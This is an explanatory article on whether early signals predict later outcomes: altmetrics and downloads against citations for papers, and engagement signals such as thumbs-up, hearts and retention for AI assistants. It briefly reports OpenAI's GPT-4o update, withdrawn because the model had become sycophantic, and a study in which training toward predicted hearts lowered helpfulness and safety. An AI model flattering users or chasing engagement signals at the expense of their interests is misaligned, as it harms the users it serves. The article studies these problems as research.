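# Do short-term engagement signals predict the long-run quality of AI outputs? A comparison with altmetrics and citations

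## What do engagement signals and altmetrics count, and what should they predict?

Altmetrics are counts of online attention to a research paper, such as tweets, news mentions, blog posts and saves in reference managers (programs for storing papers and building bibliographies). Jason Priem, a co-founder of the metrics tool ImpactStory, proposed the word in a tweet in September 2010. Supporters hoped altmetrics would show a paper's influence earlier than citations could. Companies that build AI assistants collect similar data, called engagement signals, which are quickly available traces of users' reactions to AI outputs. Some are deliberate, such as a thumbs-up, and others come from ordinary use, such as a click or a return visit.

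Engagement signals and altmetrics are appealing because they are available sooner than the outcomes they are meant to predict. Before a paper can gain a citation, someone has to read it, plan a study, find funding, carry it out and get the write-up through peer review. Some specialists recommend waiting three years before counting citations, according to Mohammadi and Thelwall (2019) in *Readership data and Research Impact*. A committee hiring this spring cannot wait that long. The results of an AI assistant's help take varying amounts of time to appear. A program may fail within a week, an exam comes at the end of term, and regret over a decision may take a year. Developers make decisions sooner than that. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, in just under a year. At that pace,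 a consequence that took three months to appear would often have concerned a version no longer in use.

### Signals from readers of papers

*Interpreting "altmetrics"* (Haustein, Bowman and Costas, 2015) sorts the acts behind these counts into accessing a paper, appraising it and applying it, with engagement generally increasing from the first to the last. Usage counts, such as views and downloads, measure access and so generally reflect the least engagement. A view means that someone accessed the paper online, sometimes only its title and abstract, while a download saves a copy to the reader's computer. The open-access publisher PLOS logs browser views and PDF downloads separately. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2014) also analysed the two separately in *From Attention to Citation, What and How Does Altmetrics Work?*, partly because earlier work suggested that people are more likely to read a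 paper later if they have saved the PDF.

Neither figure equals the number of readers. Robots crawl journal sites, some people download in bulk when they fear losing access, and publishers don't count anyone who reads a free copy elsewhere. Publishers also profit from high figures, so they have little incentive to remove false hits, which is why an industry standard called COUNTER sets rules for removing them. Mohammadi and Thelwall point out that the main readers of journals in university libraries are students, most of whom will never publish anything that could cite what they read.

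A Mendeley reader is a user who has saved the paper in Mendeley, a free reference manager owned by the publisher Elsevier. Most users are students, postdocs and researchers. They may not have read the papers they save. In a survey that Haustein and colleagues cite, 85% of users said they saved papers in order to cite them, but only 27% had read everything in their library. Saving a paper in order to cite it is about as close to a citation as an early signal can get, so reader counts should track citations better than tweet counts do.

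A tweet that links to a paper counts as a mention, whether a specialist, a journal's publicity account or a bot posts it. Many people who share papers are not researchers and don't write articles that could cite them. The count also depends on the platform. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025) compared mentions of papers from seven journals on X (formerly Twitter) and its smaller rival Bluesky. For one journal, QSS, an average of 26.93 accounts mentioned each paper on X, compared with either 0.60 or 12.44 on Bluesky, depending on the data collection method. X remained larger, but Bluesky's share was growing, so a count that covers only one platform now misses some mentions.

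News stories, blog posts, Wikipedia entries and policy documents take more effort to write than a tweet. The company Altmetric combines mentions from all of these sources into a weighted total, the Altmetric Attention Score. According to *Research Metrics in Altmetric*, a university guide from IUPUI, the company's database held more than 300 million mentions of more than 50 million research outputs in April 2026. An older table of default weights on the University of Adelaide's *Attention Score* page gives 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post, 3 for a Wikipedia entry or policy document and 1 for a tweet. Repeat mentions by the same person in one source count only once. *A 'no update' update*, a post by Christian on Altmetric's site, gives a single tweet a weight between 0.25 and just over 1, most commonly 0.25. If the news weight is still 8, one news story counts as much as 32 tweets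 at 0.25 each.

The score is awkward to use in research for two reasons. Outsiders cannot fully audit it because the company does not publish the tiers into which it sorts news outlets and accounts, according to the Metrics Toolkit's *almetric attention score* entry. The sources it counts also change. *Podcasts now count towards research impact in world first for Altmetric* (Ellis, 2025) announced the addition of podcasts in October 2025. Altmetric says that the score "measures attention, not quality" and that people attend to papers for many reasons, not all of them positive.

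### Signals from users of assistants

Explicit feedback is the easiest signal to interpret but the hardest to get. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Emoji reactions are rarer still. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta AI put hearts on roughly 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in chats about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly, so heart counts overrepresent those topics and moods.

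Every user leaves behavioural traces, even those who give no explicit feedback, but researchers have to infer what the traces mean. The conventions for interpreting them come from web search. A click on the top result counted in favour of the search engine, a quick rewording of the same query counted against it, and a dwell time (how long a user stays on a page or response) of more than 30 seconds suggested that the page was useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, explain why these interpretations can reverse for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that search engines now place above their results. Someone who spends two minutes on a linked page may have gone there because the summary failed to answer the question, or because it answered well and made them curious.

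Clicks are also becoming less common. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. Participants clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited inside the Overview about 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one, but a browsing log cannot show whether they left satisfied or gave up.

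In a chat assistant there may be nothing to click, so developers look at other acts. Users copy a passage, accept a suggested line of code, or edit what they received, and each of these is a small step towards what Haustein and colleagues call applying. Dwell time is a weaker clue, because how long a response stays on screen can overstate how long anyone spent reading it. When Chang and colleagues tracked gaze through webcams, some people read to the end, some doubled back, and some barely read the response. Users also write follow-up messages, which may contain thanks, a correction or a request for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in two large collections of real conversations and found that they were informative about users but did not consistently help in training better models. Developers also look at return visits,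 meaning whether the person opens the assistant again the next day or the next week.

### What the signals should predict

Researchers have mostly tested early signals about papers against later citations. AI developers have no single agreed outcome to test against. They would like to know an output's long-run quality, meaning how good it proves to be, judged by what it led to. There are several ways to estimate this.

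Continued use is the easiest outcome to log. Retention means that a user is still using the product after a set time. Han and colleagues measured it at days 8 to 14 after a person's first day on Meta AI, which is early for a long-run outcome. For code or a document, one can check whether the work lasts, such as whether a program still runs a month later or a colleague had to rewrite it. For learning, the outcome is what the user can do afterwards without the assistant. For conversations about personal troubles, it is the user's wellbeing some weeks later. Advice can be judged by later regret, measured as whether people who followed it would do so again. An expert can also check the output for errors, which is quick if someone pays for it and is often used as a proxy for whether the facts hold up.

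An assistant can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. A student who has an assistant do their homework every evening keeps returning but may learn very little, and a person whose problem the assistant solved may have no reason to return. OpenAI faced a similar conflict in April 2025 when it tested an update to GPT-4o. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people at the expense of their interests.

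Citations are also an imperfect proxy. An author may cite a paper because it shaped their thinking, to borrow the authority of a famous name, to fill out a historical paragraph, or to say that the paper is wrong. Papers that already have many citations attract more, and some ideas become so familiar that people stop citing the source. Practitioners who change how they treat patients after reading an article usually cite nothing. Mohammadi and Thelwall regard peer review as often the most credible single source of evidence about research, though it is slow and expensive, reviewers can be biased, and experts disagree.

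Both fields need to test whether the early signal predicts a later outcome that someone can count (downloads predicting citations, thumbs-up predicting retention) and whether that outcome reflects quality. Evidence for the first link is much more plentiful, because databases record both the signal and the outcome.

### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence on the first link consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. An *r* of 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and an *r* of 1 means they have a perfect increasing one. Because most papers get few tweets, downloads and citations while a few papers get far more, researchers often correlate the papers' ranks instead of the raw counts (Spearman's correlation).

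How useful a given correlation *r* is depends on the decision. Suppose that signal and outcome are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that a scatter plot of the two forms an oval cloud. Then *r* determines how often an item in the top tenth by the signal is also in the top tenth by the outcome. For two items picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher signal also has the better outcome is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

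| *r* | Top-tenth item by signal is also top-tenth by outcome | Higher signal goes with better outcome in a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 80% |

At *r* = 0.5, which social scientists would usually call a respectable correlation, about two thirds of the items in the top tenth on the early signal are not in the top tenth on the later outcome. At 0.2, the signal is only a little better than chance at identifying the later top tenth. A signal that is unreliable for one paper can still rank two research groups fairly well over hundreds of papers, or two versions of an assistant over a million responses, because much of the noise cancels. Averaging does not remove biases that affect one group or version more than the other.

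A signal can also correlate much less with quality than it does with citations. If the signal correlates at 0.5 with citations, citations correlate at 0.5 with quality, and the signal has no other connection to quality, then the signal and quality correlate at only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Without that last condition, their correlation could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Since it could even be negative, the only way to find out is to compare the signal with quality directly.

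### Predicting, causing and optimizing

Developers of AI assistants can use A/B tests and reward models, which researchers who study citations mostly lack. An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the versions. A reward model is trained to predict a rating. Han and colleagues built one from a million examples of Meta AI conversations, each labelled by whether the user had given the response a heart. Given a new conversation and response, it estimates the probability of a heart. Developers can use that estimate to compare candidate assistants before release or to train an assistant. In training, the assistant writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

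A signal can predict an outcome without causing it. It predicts the outcome if items with more of the signal tend to have more of the outcome. Records of past behaviour can establish this, and it is enough for deciding which papers to read first. A signal causes an outcome if adding more of the signal would change the outcome, for instance if tweeting about a paper brings it citations it would not otherwise have had. Testing this requires an intervention, ideally a random one, because a good paper may attract both tweets and citations without either producing the other. An A/B test of two assistants can show that one version earns more hearts, but it can't show whether a heart helps bring a user back, because it randomizes the versions and not the hearts.

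The most important claim for training is that a signal is safe to optimize, meaning that when people or algorithms push it up, the outcome rises or at least does not fall. Predicting the outcome well in past data does not guarantee this, because the push changes which items score well. Download counts, for example, predict citations tolerably, but Mohammadi and Thelwall consider them too easy to manipulate for formal evaluations, where authors would have a motive to inflate them. Showing that a signal raises citations would not help much either. If publicity brings citations regardless of merit, a campaign can raise a weak paper's tweets and citations without improving its quality.

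Han and colleagues found the same gap with hearts. New users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay with Meta AI. The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant, giving the heart-predicting model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. In an A/B test, the versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the baseline. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight.

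## How well do downloads, page views and altmetrics predict citations?

Researchers have published hundreds of correlations between the attention a paper receives and its citations. Mendeley saves correlate most strongly with citations, typically between 0.3 and 0.55, and downloads probably correlate almost as strongly. Blog posts and news stories have much weaker correlations, and estimates for tweets range from almost zero to 0.36. Many of these figures compare attention and citations counted at about the same time. Attention in a paper's first weeks or months tends to predict later citations less well, and the journal in which a paper appears predicts them at least as well as this early attention does.

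### Pooled correlations

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one weighted average. Bornmann (2015), in *Alternative metrics in scientometrics*, pooled correlations of citations with tweets, blog posts and saves in the reference managers Mendeley and CiteULike. Erdt, Nagarajan and colleagues (2016), in *Altmetrics*, covered more platforms. By April 2022, researchers could pool 914 correlations from 111 studies, now including usage counts.

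| Signal | Bornmann | Erdt and colleagues | 111 studies to April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendeley readers | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Downloads and page views | – | – | 0.45 |
| CiteULike saves | 0.23 | 0.29 | – |
| Tweets | 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Blog posts | 0.12 | 0.12 | weak |
| Facebook posts | – | 0.12 | weak |
| Wikipedia mentions | – | 0.10 | not clearly above 0 |
| Altmetric Attention Score | – | – | 0.18 |

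In 2021, Kolahi and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.19 between the Attention Score and citations across 27 studies in the health sciences. The later estimate of 0.18 has a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.36, so the score may have no general relation to citations. One reason may be that it combines kinds of mention that correlate differently with citations.

Mendeley comes first in all three columns. The three estimates for tweets differ so much that tweets look useless as a predictor by one estimate and respectable by another.

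### Why the estimates for tweets disagree

Bornmann weighted each study by its sample size. Three very large samples therefore carried 98% of the weight in the figure for tweets, and their correlations were −0.19, 0.11 and 0.17. Multiplied by their weights, they nearly cancel out:

0.394 × (−0.19) + 0.393 × 0.11 + 0.194 × 0.17 ≈ 0.001

The other six correlations came from smaller samples, ranged from 0.00 to 0.45 and hardly affected the pooled result. Only three of the nine correlations were close to zero, though Bornmann took the pooled 0.003 to mean that tweets and citations were uncorrelated in all the studies. The unweighted average of the nine is 0.13. Erdt and colleagues got 0.11 with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs from study to study and so gives small studies more weight.

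The negative correlation probably arises because older papers have had longer to collect citations, while newer ones came out when more people were using Twitter. In a sample that mixes old and new papers, those with the most tweets may have the fewest citations just because they are new. Bornmann warned about changes of this kind and thought it problematic to average results across fields or years.

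In the analysis that produced the 0.36, tweets correlated less (by 0.24) with citations counted in Web of Science, a selective database, than with citations from broader sources such as Google Scholar and Dimensions. If 0.36 is the estimate for the broader sources, as the baseline in such a model normally is, the estimate for Web of Science is a little over 0.1, about the same as Erdt and colleagues found. Nearly all the variation in the tweet correlations (93%) was within studies, which means that the same team using the same method often got quite different results for different sets of papers, so no single number describes tweets in general.

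The estimates for Mendeley are much closer together, and the lowest, 0.37, may partly reflect the inclusion of papers that nobody has saved. When Erdt and colleagues pooled only the studies that left such papers out, the correlation rose to 0.55. For tweets, leaving out papers with none raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.16. But the studies that exclude zeros also differ from the others in other ways, and across the 111 studies, excluding zeros made no reliable difference to the Mendeley correlation.

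These averages are all less precise than they look, because many of the studies use the same databases and sometimes the same papers. Bornmann pointed out that a paper that appears in three studies counts three times.

### Forecasts from the first weeks

A test of whether a signal predicts citations has to record the signal first and count the citations later. Thelwall and Nevill (2018), in *Could scientists use Altmetric.com scores to predict longer term citation counts?*, observed that researchers had almost always used citation counts from the same date as the altmetrics. This can make a signal look more or less predictive than it is. A few years after publication, some of a paper's readers will have found it through a citation, so part of the correlation comes from citations bringing in readers. In the first weeks, almost no paper has been cited, so even a good early signal has almost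 no citations to correlate with.

Thelwall (2018), in *Early Mendeley readers correlate with later citation counts*, counted readers early and compared them with later citations. On 2 February 2016 he collected all the 2016 articles that Scopus, a large citation database, then listed in ten fields. The articles were at most about a month old by official publication date, although some had been online earlier. He recorded their Mendeley readers and citations immediately, then counted both again in late September 2017, nearly 20 months later. The table gives Spearman correlations, treating articles missing from Mendeley as having no readers.

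| Field | Articles | Early readers with later citations | Early citations with later citations | Later readers with later citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and manufacturing engineering | 648 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| History | 174 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Sociology and political science | 592 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Condensed matter physics | 1,252 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Genetics | 803 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
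| Electrochemistry | 1,161 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Geochemistry and petrology | 866 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Computer science applications | 901 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Occupational therapy | 36 | 0.12 | no early citations | 0.34 |
| Maternity and midwifery | 18 | −0.01 | no early citations | 0.65 |

In each of the eight larger fields, early reader counts predicted later citations better than early citation counts did, mostly because articles gain readers sooner than citations. In February 2016, the average article had about one reader and, in every field, fewer than 0.1 citations. Early citations could therefore separate a handful of papers from the rest but could not rank the rest. The two small fields provide little evidence either way. Maternity and midwifery, for example, had 18 articles and a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.46.

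The last column shows how much a same-time comparison overstates the predictive power of reader counts. In all eight larger fields, reader counts from September 2017 correlated more strongly with that month's citations than the early reader counts did, by 0.03 to 0.18. Same-time correlations from February 2016 ranged from −0.03 to 0.32, which would have wrongly suggested that early reader counts were almost useless as a predictor.

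A correlation of 0.4 is in the middle of Thelwall's range. Under the bell-curve assumption, if two papers are picked at random, the one with more early readers will end up with more citations about 63% of the time. That is better than guessing, but only a small advantage when deciding about one person's career. Thelwall recommended using the counts for papers up to about two years old, if nobody had a motive to inflate them.

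Early Mendeley readers are also scarce in absolute terms. Thelwall, in *Are Mendeley reader counts high enough for research evaluations*, examined 104,520 articles from ten disciplines in the second half of 2016 and found an average of 0.1 to 0.8 readers in the month when an article first appeared in Scopus. That was still about ten times the average number of citations. In transportation journals, average citations lagged behind average readers by at least 18 months, according to LSE's *Mendeley reader counts offer early evidence of the scholarly impact* (2017).

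### Early altmetrics compared with the journal

Thelwall and Nevill compared a complete set of Altmetric's data from November 2015 with Scopus citations from October 2017, for articles published earlier in 2015 in 30 narrow fields, such as algebra and chiropractic. Across all articles, the median correlation with citations was 0.25 for Mendeley readers, 0.20 for tweets, 0.11 for Facebook posts, and 0.08 for both blog posts and news stories.

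The Mendeley figure is lower than in Thelwall's ten fields partly because Altmetric looked up Mendeley readers only for articles it had already found through another source, such as a tweet. Many articles with readers therefore appeared in the data with none. When Thelwall and Nevill kept only the 27% of articles with at least one recorded mention, the correlation for Mendeley rose to 0.39 and the one for tweets fell to 0.14.

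They also tested the journal's average citation rate, which is available on the day an article is published. They used CiteScore, which Scopus calculates in much the same way as the better-known journal impact factor. Its median correlation with an article's later citations was 0.52, about double that of Mendeley readers, and its correlation was higher in 29 of the 30 fields.

That comparison slightly understates how well Mendeley reader counts predict citations because of the missing readers. A second comparison covers only articles with some recorded attention and measures how much of the variation in the logarithm of citation counts an equation can account for.

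| Information in the equation | Median share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| Altmetrics without Mendeley | 5% |
| CiteScore alone | 20% |
| Altmetrics with Mendeley | 21% |
| Altmetrics, Mendeley and CiteScore | 32% |

Here the journal and the altmetrics predict citations almost equally well, and combining them improves the prediction, so reader counts contain some information about an article that its journal does not. The best forecast leaves two thirds of the variation in citations unexplained. Without Mendeley, the altmetrics are weak predictors in most fields.

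The logarithms matter because the counts are so skewed. A paper with 400 citations would otherwise dominate the fit, and so would a paper that went viral. Thelwall and Nevill replaced every count *x* with ln(1 + *x*), which shrinks the gaps between large numbers and copes with zeros. For advanced and specialised nursing, where prediction worked best, the equation for an article with readers and tweets but no other mentions comes to:

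1 + citations = e^0.38 × (1 + readers)^0.55 × (1 + tweets)^0.36

For a nursing article with three readers and three tweets, the formula predicts about 4.2 citations. The prediction rises to 6.6 with seven readers and three tweets, and to 5.6 with three readers and seven tweets. But nursing is unusual. In artificial intelligence the exponent for tweets was −0.15, so among articles with equal numbers of readers and other mentions, those with more tweets tended to have slightly fewer citations.

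Thelwall and Nevill use the word "prediction" loosely, because they fitted each equation to the same articles whose citations it was supposed to predict. A strict test would apply the 2015 equation to articles from a later year. However, their articles ranged from one day to eleven months old in November 2015, which probably weakened the results. For articles that were already two years old when Altmetric recorded the attention, the same method explained 39% of the variation in citations two years later, compared with 22% for articles in their first year. Waiting longer improves the forecast but makes it less useful as an early signal.

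### Downloads and page views

Usage counts cover more readers than saves and tweets do, because they include nearly everyone who reads a paper online. A 2014 survey found that only 5–8% of researchers used Mendeley, and Thelwall estimates from this that each Mendeley reader represents 10 to 20 actual readers. He says that downloads are, in theory, almost ideal evidence of interest. But publishers don't routinely share download counts, so there are fewer studies of them.

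The pooled correlation between usage counts and citations is 0.45 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.55), based on 95 correlations from 19 studies. The interval for Mendeley saves, 0.49 to 0.58, overlaps with this one, so it is not certain that saves predict citations better than usage counts do. Some of the usage studies counted page views, some PDF downloads, and some a combination, so the pooled correlation doesn't show whether downloads predict citations better than page views.

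*Earlier Web Usage Statistics as Predictors of Later Citation Impact*, an early study by Brody and Harnad, tested only full-text downloads. It covered papers on arXiv, an online archive where physicists and others post papers, often before peer review. The download data came from the logs of arXiv's UK mirror site, with about 4.7 million requests between August 1999 and October 2004, and the citation data came from a database of citations between papers in the archive. For 14,442 papers in high-energy physics, downloads and citations over two years had a correlation of 0.42, again after taking logarithms. The correlation had already reached that level by six months. For papers posted in 2000, with three to four years of data, it was 0.45.

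Having a result after six months is useful in physics, where a paper typically takes about five years to collect half of the citations it will ever get. But two years of downloads and two years of citations overlap, and Brody and Harnad expected each to increase the other. Someone downloads a paper and cites it, then a second person sees the citation, downloads the paper and perhaps cites it too. Some of the downloads in the two-year figure will therefore have come from people who followed a citation. This affects early downloads less because there are fewer citations to follow, so the six-month result is more interesting than the two-year one.

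Across all 72,279 papers posted to the archive from 2000 on, the correlation was lower, at 0.34. The gap may partly reflect missing citation data rather than a difference between fields. The database could find more of the citations in high-energy physics because nearly everyone in that field already posted their papers to the archive, and a specialist library supplied the details of the published versions. It missed more citations in other fields, which weakens the correlation even when the download counts are accurate.

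Many papers in the scatter plot had many downloads but few citations, while few papers had the reverse. Brody and Harnad suggest that uncounted citations caused some of this. Readers who never write papers, such as most students, would produce the same pattern. A low download count is therefore better evidence of few future citations than a high count is of many.

### Who leaves the signal

Bornmann explained the ranking of the signals by saying that the more a platform's users focus on research, the better its counts correlate with citations. People use reference managers mainly to write papers, whereas only about one scientist in 40 was active on Twitter in 2012.

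The timing of tweets supports the same conclusion. About 40% of the tweets that link to a paper appear within a week of its publication. People who tweet that early may be reacting to the title, the topic or a press release, and few can have tried to use the results. Saving a paper is also quick, but people who save one usually plan to return to it.

Thelwall and Nevill found support for this in a factor analysis, which sorts measures into groups that tend to rise and fall together. They analysed papers from 2013, using counts from October 2017. In all 29 fields where the method worked, citations and Mendeley readers fell into the same group. News stories and blog posts formed a separate group in 12 of the fields. The group that tweets fell into varied between fields without a clear pattern. In the same data, the median correlation with citations was 0.62 for Mendeley readers and 0.08 for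 tweets.

Some signals look weaker than they are because they are rare. Only 1.3% of the 2015 articles had a blog mention. Suppose a share *p* of papers has one mention each and the rest have none. Even if the mentioned papers were the most cited ones, the Spearman correlation could not exceed about √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), because all the other papers tie for last place. With *p* = 0.013, that ceiling is 0.20. The actual correlation for blogs was 0.08, around two fifths of the ceiling. A blog mention may therefore be a fair sign that a paper will be well cited, even though the lack of one is almost no evidence about its future citations.

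Tweets correlate weakly with citations even though they are common. Among the 2015 articles with any recorded attention, 94% had at least one tweet and 70% had at least one Mendeley reader, but the correlation with citations was 0.14 for tweets and 0.39 for readers. The difference may be due to who tweets, or why. Bornmann also considered the possibility that tweets are close to random, which would produce the same low correlation whoever wrote them.

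To separate these explanations, researchers need to know who is tweeting, but studies long used different categories of users. *Who are tweeting about academic publications?* combines 23 studies, covering 79,014 users and more than 20 million tweets, under one scheme of 11 user types. With such a scheme, researchers could calculate separate correlations for scientists' tweets and everyone else's, which would test the explanations much more directly than comparing platforms does.

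One early result fits the audience explanation well. In 2011 Eysenbach reported that tweets, together with time since publication, accounted for 27% of the variation in citations to articles in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The researchers who might cite a journal about the internet and health probably included an unusual number of Twitter users. The result helped make tweets look promising, but it did not hold in most other fields. In Thelwall and Nevill's data, altmetrics without Mendeley accounted for more than 9% of the variation in only four of 30 fields.

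### Differences between fields

Fields differ in how often their papers receive any attention. Erdt and colleagues found that 71% of papers in biomedicine and health had at least one Mendeley reader, compared with 35% in the natural sciences and engineering. The share of papers mentioned on Twitter ranged from 12% in mathematics and computer science to 39% in the social sciences and humanities. It is therefore normal for a mathematics paper to have no tweets, and raw counts for mathematics and sociology papers are not comparable.

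The evidence on whether the correlations differ by field is mixed. Erdt and colleagues pooled correlations between Mendeley reader counts and Web of Science citations, and found 0.45 for the social sciences and humanities, 0.37 for biomedicine and the life sciences, and 0.21 for the natural sciences and engineering. But engineering had the highest correlation in Thelwall's forecasts, and across the 111 studies field had no reliable effect on the correlation for either Mendeley or usage counts. The citation database can matter more than the field. In biomedicine, the pooled Mendeley correlation was 0.37 with Web of Science citations and 0.70 with Scopus citations, though the two figures come from different studies.

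Some apparent differences between fields rest on very few papers. Erdt and colleagues report a correlation between tweets and citations of 0.34 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.11 in biomedicine. The biomedical figure comes from nearly 1.4 million papers, but the social sciences and humanities figure comes from only 56 and has a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.56. That interval includes 0.11, so the difference could be due to chance.

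Field seems to matter for the Attention Score, which correlated more strongly with citations in the natural sciences than in the social sciences. The safest practice is to compare a paper only with others in the same field published within the same few months. Mixing fields can also inflate a correlation. If geneticists save and cite more papers than historians do, saves will correlate with citations in a combined sample even if the two are unrelated within either field.

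### Changes in the signals since these studies

Thelwall and Nevill's forecasts assume that the system producing the counts stays the same, but it has changed. CiteULike and Google+, both used in their equations, closed in 2019. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and many researchers have since moved some or all of their posting to Bluesky. The 111 pooled studies were all published by April 2022, and most of the papers they cover came out between 2009 and 2016, so the correlations for tweets date from when the platform had a different set of users.

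If the audience explanation is right and researchers move from X to Bluesky while publicity accounts and the general public stay, mentions on X would predict citations less well, and mentions on Bluesky could predict them better than tweets ever did. For now, small counts limit how well Bluesky mentions can predict citations. At the lower of the two figures given earlier for the journal QSS, 0.6 Bluesky accounts per paper, ties between papers would be enough to hold the correlation down. At the higher figure, about 12, ties would matter much less, so whether Bluesky looks useful could depend on how the mentions are collected.

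When researchers switch platforms, mention counts also become harder to compare over time. A paper from 2016 and one from 2026 could interest the same number of researchers but get very different numbers of mentions. Ranking papers only against others published in the same month avoids most of this problem, as long as researchers in different fields have switched at similar rates. Mendeley reader counts and usage counts have looked steadier. In the pooled studies, the papers' publication year made no detectable difference to the correlations of these counts with citations, although that evidence is several years old.

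Robots still distort usage counts. In their study, Brody and Harnad removed requests from common search-engine robots and counted at most one download of a paper per computer address per day. The daily limit also discarded downloads by real readers, since everyone at an institution may share one address. AI has added new kinds of traffic, including crawlers that collect text for training models and assistants that fetch papers to answer questions.

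How much automated downloads weaken the correlation with citations depends on which papers the software fetches. If crawlers download every paper equally often, each count rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. If they download some papers more than others, for reasons unrelated to human interest, the correlation is multiplied by the square root of the share of the variance in downloads that comes from people. For example, if software produced half of the variance, a correlation of 0.45 would drop to 0.45 × √0.5, or about 0.32.

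Software may also download already prominent papers more often, for instance because it follows links and reference lists. Download counts could then correlate with citations as well as before, or even better, while becoming a poorer measure of how many people had read a paper. Downloads by AI assistants are even harder to classify. An assistant might open forty papers to answer one question, and the person who asked might look at two of them. Excluding all forty downloads would miss the two papers the person looked at, while including them all would count 38 that nobody read.

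## Does early attention cause citations, and does it track research quality?

A correlation between attention and citations could arise in three ways. Attention may cause citations, since researchers can only cite papers they know about. Good papers may get more of both. Or something other than quality, such as a famous author, a prestigious journal or a fashionable topic, may increase both.

Trials that publicise randomly chosen papers can test the first explanation. To tell the other two apart, we need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity, such as experts' scores or attempts to repeat a study.

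*The Patterns and Impact of Social Media Exposure of Journal Publications*, a study without random assignment, covers 1,666 articles in five gastroenterology journals. The 477 articles that the journals had tweeted averaged 36.9 citations, against 27.4 for the rest. After adjustment for other differences between the articles, the tweeted ones still had about 13 more citations. But editors choose what to tweet, and they may choose a paper for the same reasons that later lead researchers to cite it. Adjustment can't account for those reasons if nobody recorded them.

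Research on open access shows how misleading such a gap can be. *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform* (Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach, 2021) reports that observational studies found 50% to 200% more citations for free articles than for paywalled ones. But when Phil Davis made randomly chosen articles free, this did not increase their citations over three years. The observational studies may have found a gap because prominent authors were more likely to pay for open access, or because authors paid for it on their best papers.

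### Randomized trials of tweeting

The largest reported citation gain comes from thoracic surgery. In *Social media improves cardiothoracic surgery literature dissemination* (2020), Luc, Archer and colleagues randomly split 112 articles between a tweeted group and a control group. For 14 days in June 2018, one surgeon tweeted four articles a day and 11 colleagues retweeted them, to a combined 52,893 followers. *Does tweeting improve citations?* (2021), by the same team, reported that after a year the tweeted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the control articles.

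Davis (2020) doubted the result in *Intention to Tweet*. The paper did not name its source of citations, and at first he could find only 23 of the 56 tweeted articles in the surgeons' Twitter histories. The team would not share its data, so he rebuilt the dataset from a list of titles in an earlier paper. His reanalysis, *tweeting study yields no benefit* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2020), found 5.5 citations per tweeted article and 4.9 per control article a median of 2.4 years after publication. If tweets had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time (p = 0.47). The list of titles also contained 16 editorials and three reviews, although the trial was supposed to include only original research.

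Luc and two co-authors stood by their findings, replying that the raw data were their intellectual property and that counts at 2.4 years could not refute counts at one year. The control articles could have caught up by then. Davis (2020), in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, then checked each year separately and found no gap in any of them, with a first-year average of 1.5 citations in both groups. The biologist Trevor Branch pointed out in a comment that this was below the figure Luc's team reported for tweeted articles and above their figure for controls. Citations only accumulate, so for timing to explain both differences, Davis would have had to count earlier than Luc's team for the tweeted articles and later for the controls. Different databases or starting dates might explain some of the mismatch. Even so, the reported gain is weak evidence while it appears only in data that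 nobody else can check.

Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues also reported a gain in a larger cardiology trial, which randomized 694 articles from the journals of the European Society of Cardiology and tweeted half of them. The citation gain was 43% in their preliminary 2020 report but only 12% in the final 2022 report. They analysed the counts with a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance equals the mean. Citation counts are too skewed for that assumption to hold, so the result looks much more precise than it is.

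Davis (2022), in *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance*, reproduced the published gain of 12%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 15%. When he used a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation, the gain was 13%, but the interval ran from −5% to 33%. Three other standard tests also failed to rule out chance.

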